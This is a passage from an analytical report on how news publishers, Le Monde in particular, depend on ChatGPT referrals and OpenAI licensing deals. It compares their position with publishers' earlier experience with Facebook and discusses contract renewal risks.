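A publisher that gets subscribers through ChatGPT depends on OpenAI's decisions about its product. The sharp drop in ChatGPT referrals mentioned earlier is an example. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT commands 92% of AI referral traffic* (2026), by David Bell, describes the drop using a study by Previsible, a company he co-founded. Visits from ChatGPT fell 52%, from 448,412 in October 2025 to 213,345 in November. Visits from all chatbots together were back at 442,609 in December. The study covers 166 websites in many industries, including software, shops, law and publishing, so it doesn't show what happened at newspapers in particular.

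Bell thinks a change to OpenAI's model "likely" caused the drop. What's New in Publishing instead attributed the recovery to the change, which isn't what Bell wrote. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because Bell's numbers are slightly inconsistent. He describes the 428,203 visits from all chatbots in February 2026 as a new high, but the October figure for ChatGPT alone was higher.

Search Engine Journal also reported that ChatGPT mentioned websites a third less often in October and that the decline continued in November. It attributed the decline to the software that chooses which OpenAI model answers a question, because ChatGPT was citing fewer sources. The share of ChatGPT sessions that include a web search ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026, according to Semrush data in MediaPost's *Search Fills the Gaps for AI Chat*. Only some of ChatGPT's answers can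 send readers to new articles, and OpenAI can change how many do without telling publishers.

In the example of the three sites, the national daily gets 280 subscribers a month from Google Search after its losses and 130 from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's visits fell by 52% and its conversion rate stayed the same, the newspaper would gain 342 subscribers that month instead of 410, but those who joined earlier would keep paying. The free site has no subscribers, so it would lose the income from visits as soon as they stopped.

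Le Monde can't easily reduce this risk by working with other AI companies. ChatGPT sent 92.4% of the chatbot visits in Previsible's study. Visits from Perplexity peaked in March 2025, two months before it signed with Le Monde, and have since fallen by 61%. The contracts with Perplexity and Meta diversify Le Monde's licensing income much more than its traffic. Le Monde's own apps offer better protection, because people who open them don't need ChatGPT or Google to reach the paper.

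Most publishers still depend far more on Google, which supplies roughly 80% of their referrals, according to TollBit's data. A sudden change at OpenAI could reduce Le Monde's growth, while a similar change at Google could threaten a free site's survival.

### What Facebook did

Publishers had a similar experience with Facebook, which once offered them readers and money. In February 2021 it promised to spend $1 billion on journalism over three years, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero*. In 2022 it moved engineers off its News tab and chose not to renew its licences for the articles shown there. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook blocked news there. Publishers that had relied on Facebook for visits and fees lost some of both within about two years.

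OpenAI has a stronger reason to keep paying publishers than Facebook had. Facebook could fill its feed with videos and posts from friends, but ChatGPT can't answer questions about today's events without somebody's reporting. That reporting doesn't necessarily have to come from Le Monde, because a chatbot could get the main facts of most French stories from a news agency or a free site. The newspapers with the most exclusive reporting are therefore in the best position to keep their contracts.

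### When a contract ends

Le Monde's agreement with OpenAI runs for several years from March 2024, but no end date seems to be public. If the two companies don't renew it, the fee will stop and OpenAI will no longer have to show the newspaper's logo and link. ChatGPT might still link to Le Monde, as it does to many publishers without a contract, so it would probably still bring in some new subscribers. In renewal talks, Le Monde's bargaining power would come from its future articles, since OpenAI's models would already have learned from the old ones.

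OpenAI has renewed at least some of its agreements. Future (2026), a British magazine publisher, announced on 3 December that it had extended its contract to supply specialist news and lifestyle articles to ChatGPT. In July OpenAI also renewed its $5 million programme with the American Journalism Project, which funds local news. These renewals are encouraging for Le Monde, although a renewed contract can pay less than the original.

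The price OpenAI pays publishers may depend on the New York Times's lawsuit against it, since the ruling would strengthen or weaken American publishers' position. The ruling wouldn't bind French courts, and Le Monde could still rely on its neighbouring right. But OpenAI may be less willing to pay to train on a French newspaper if it can train on American ones for free.
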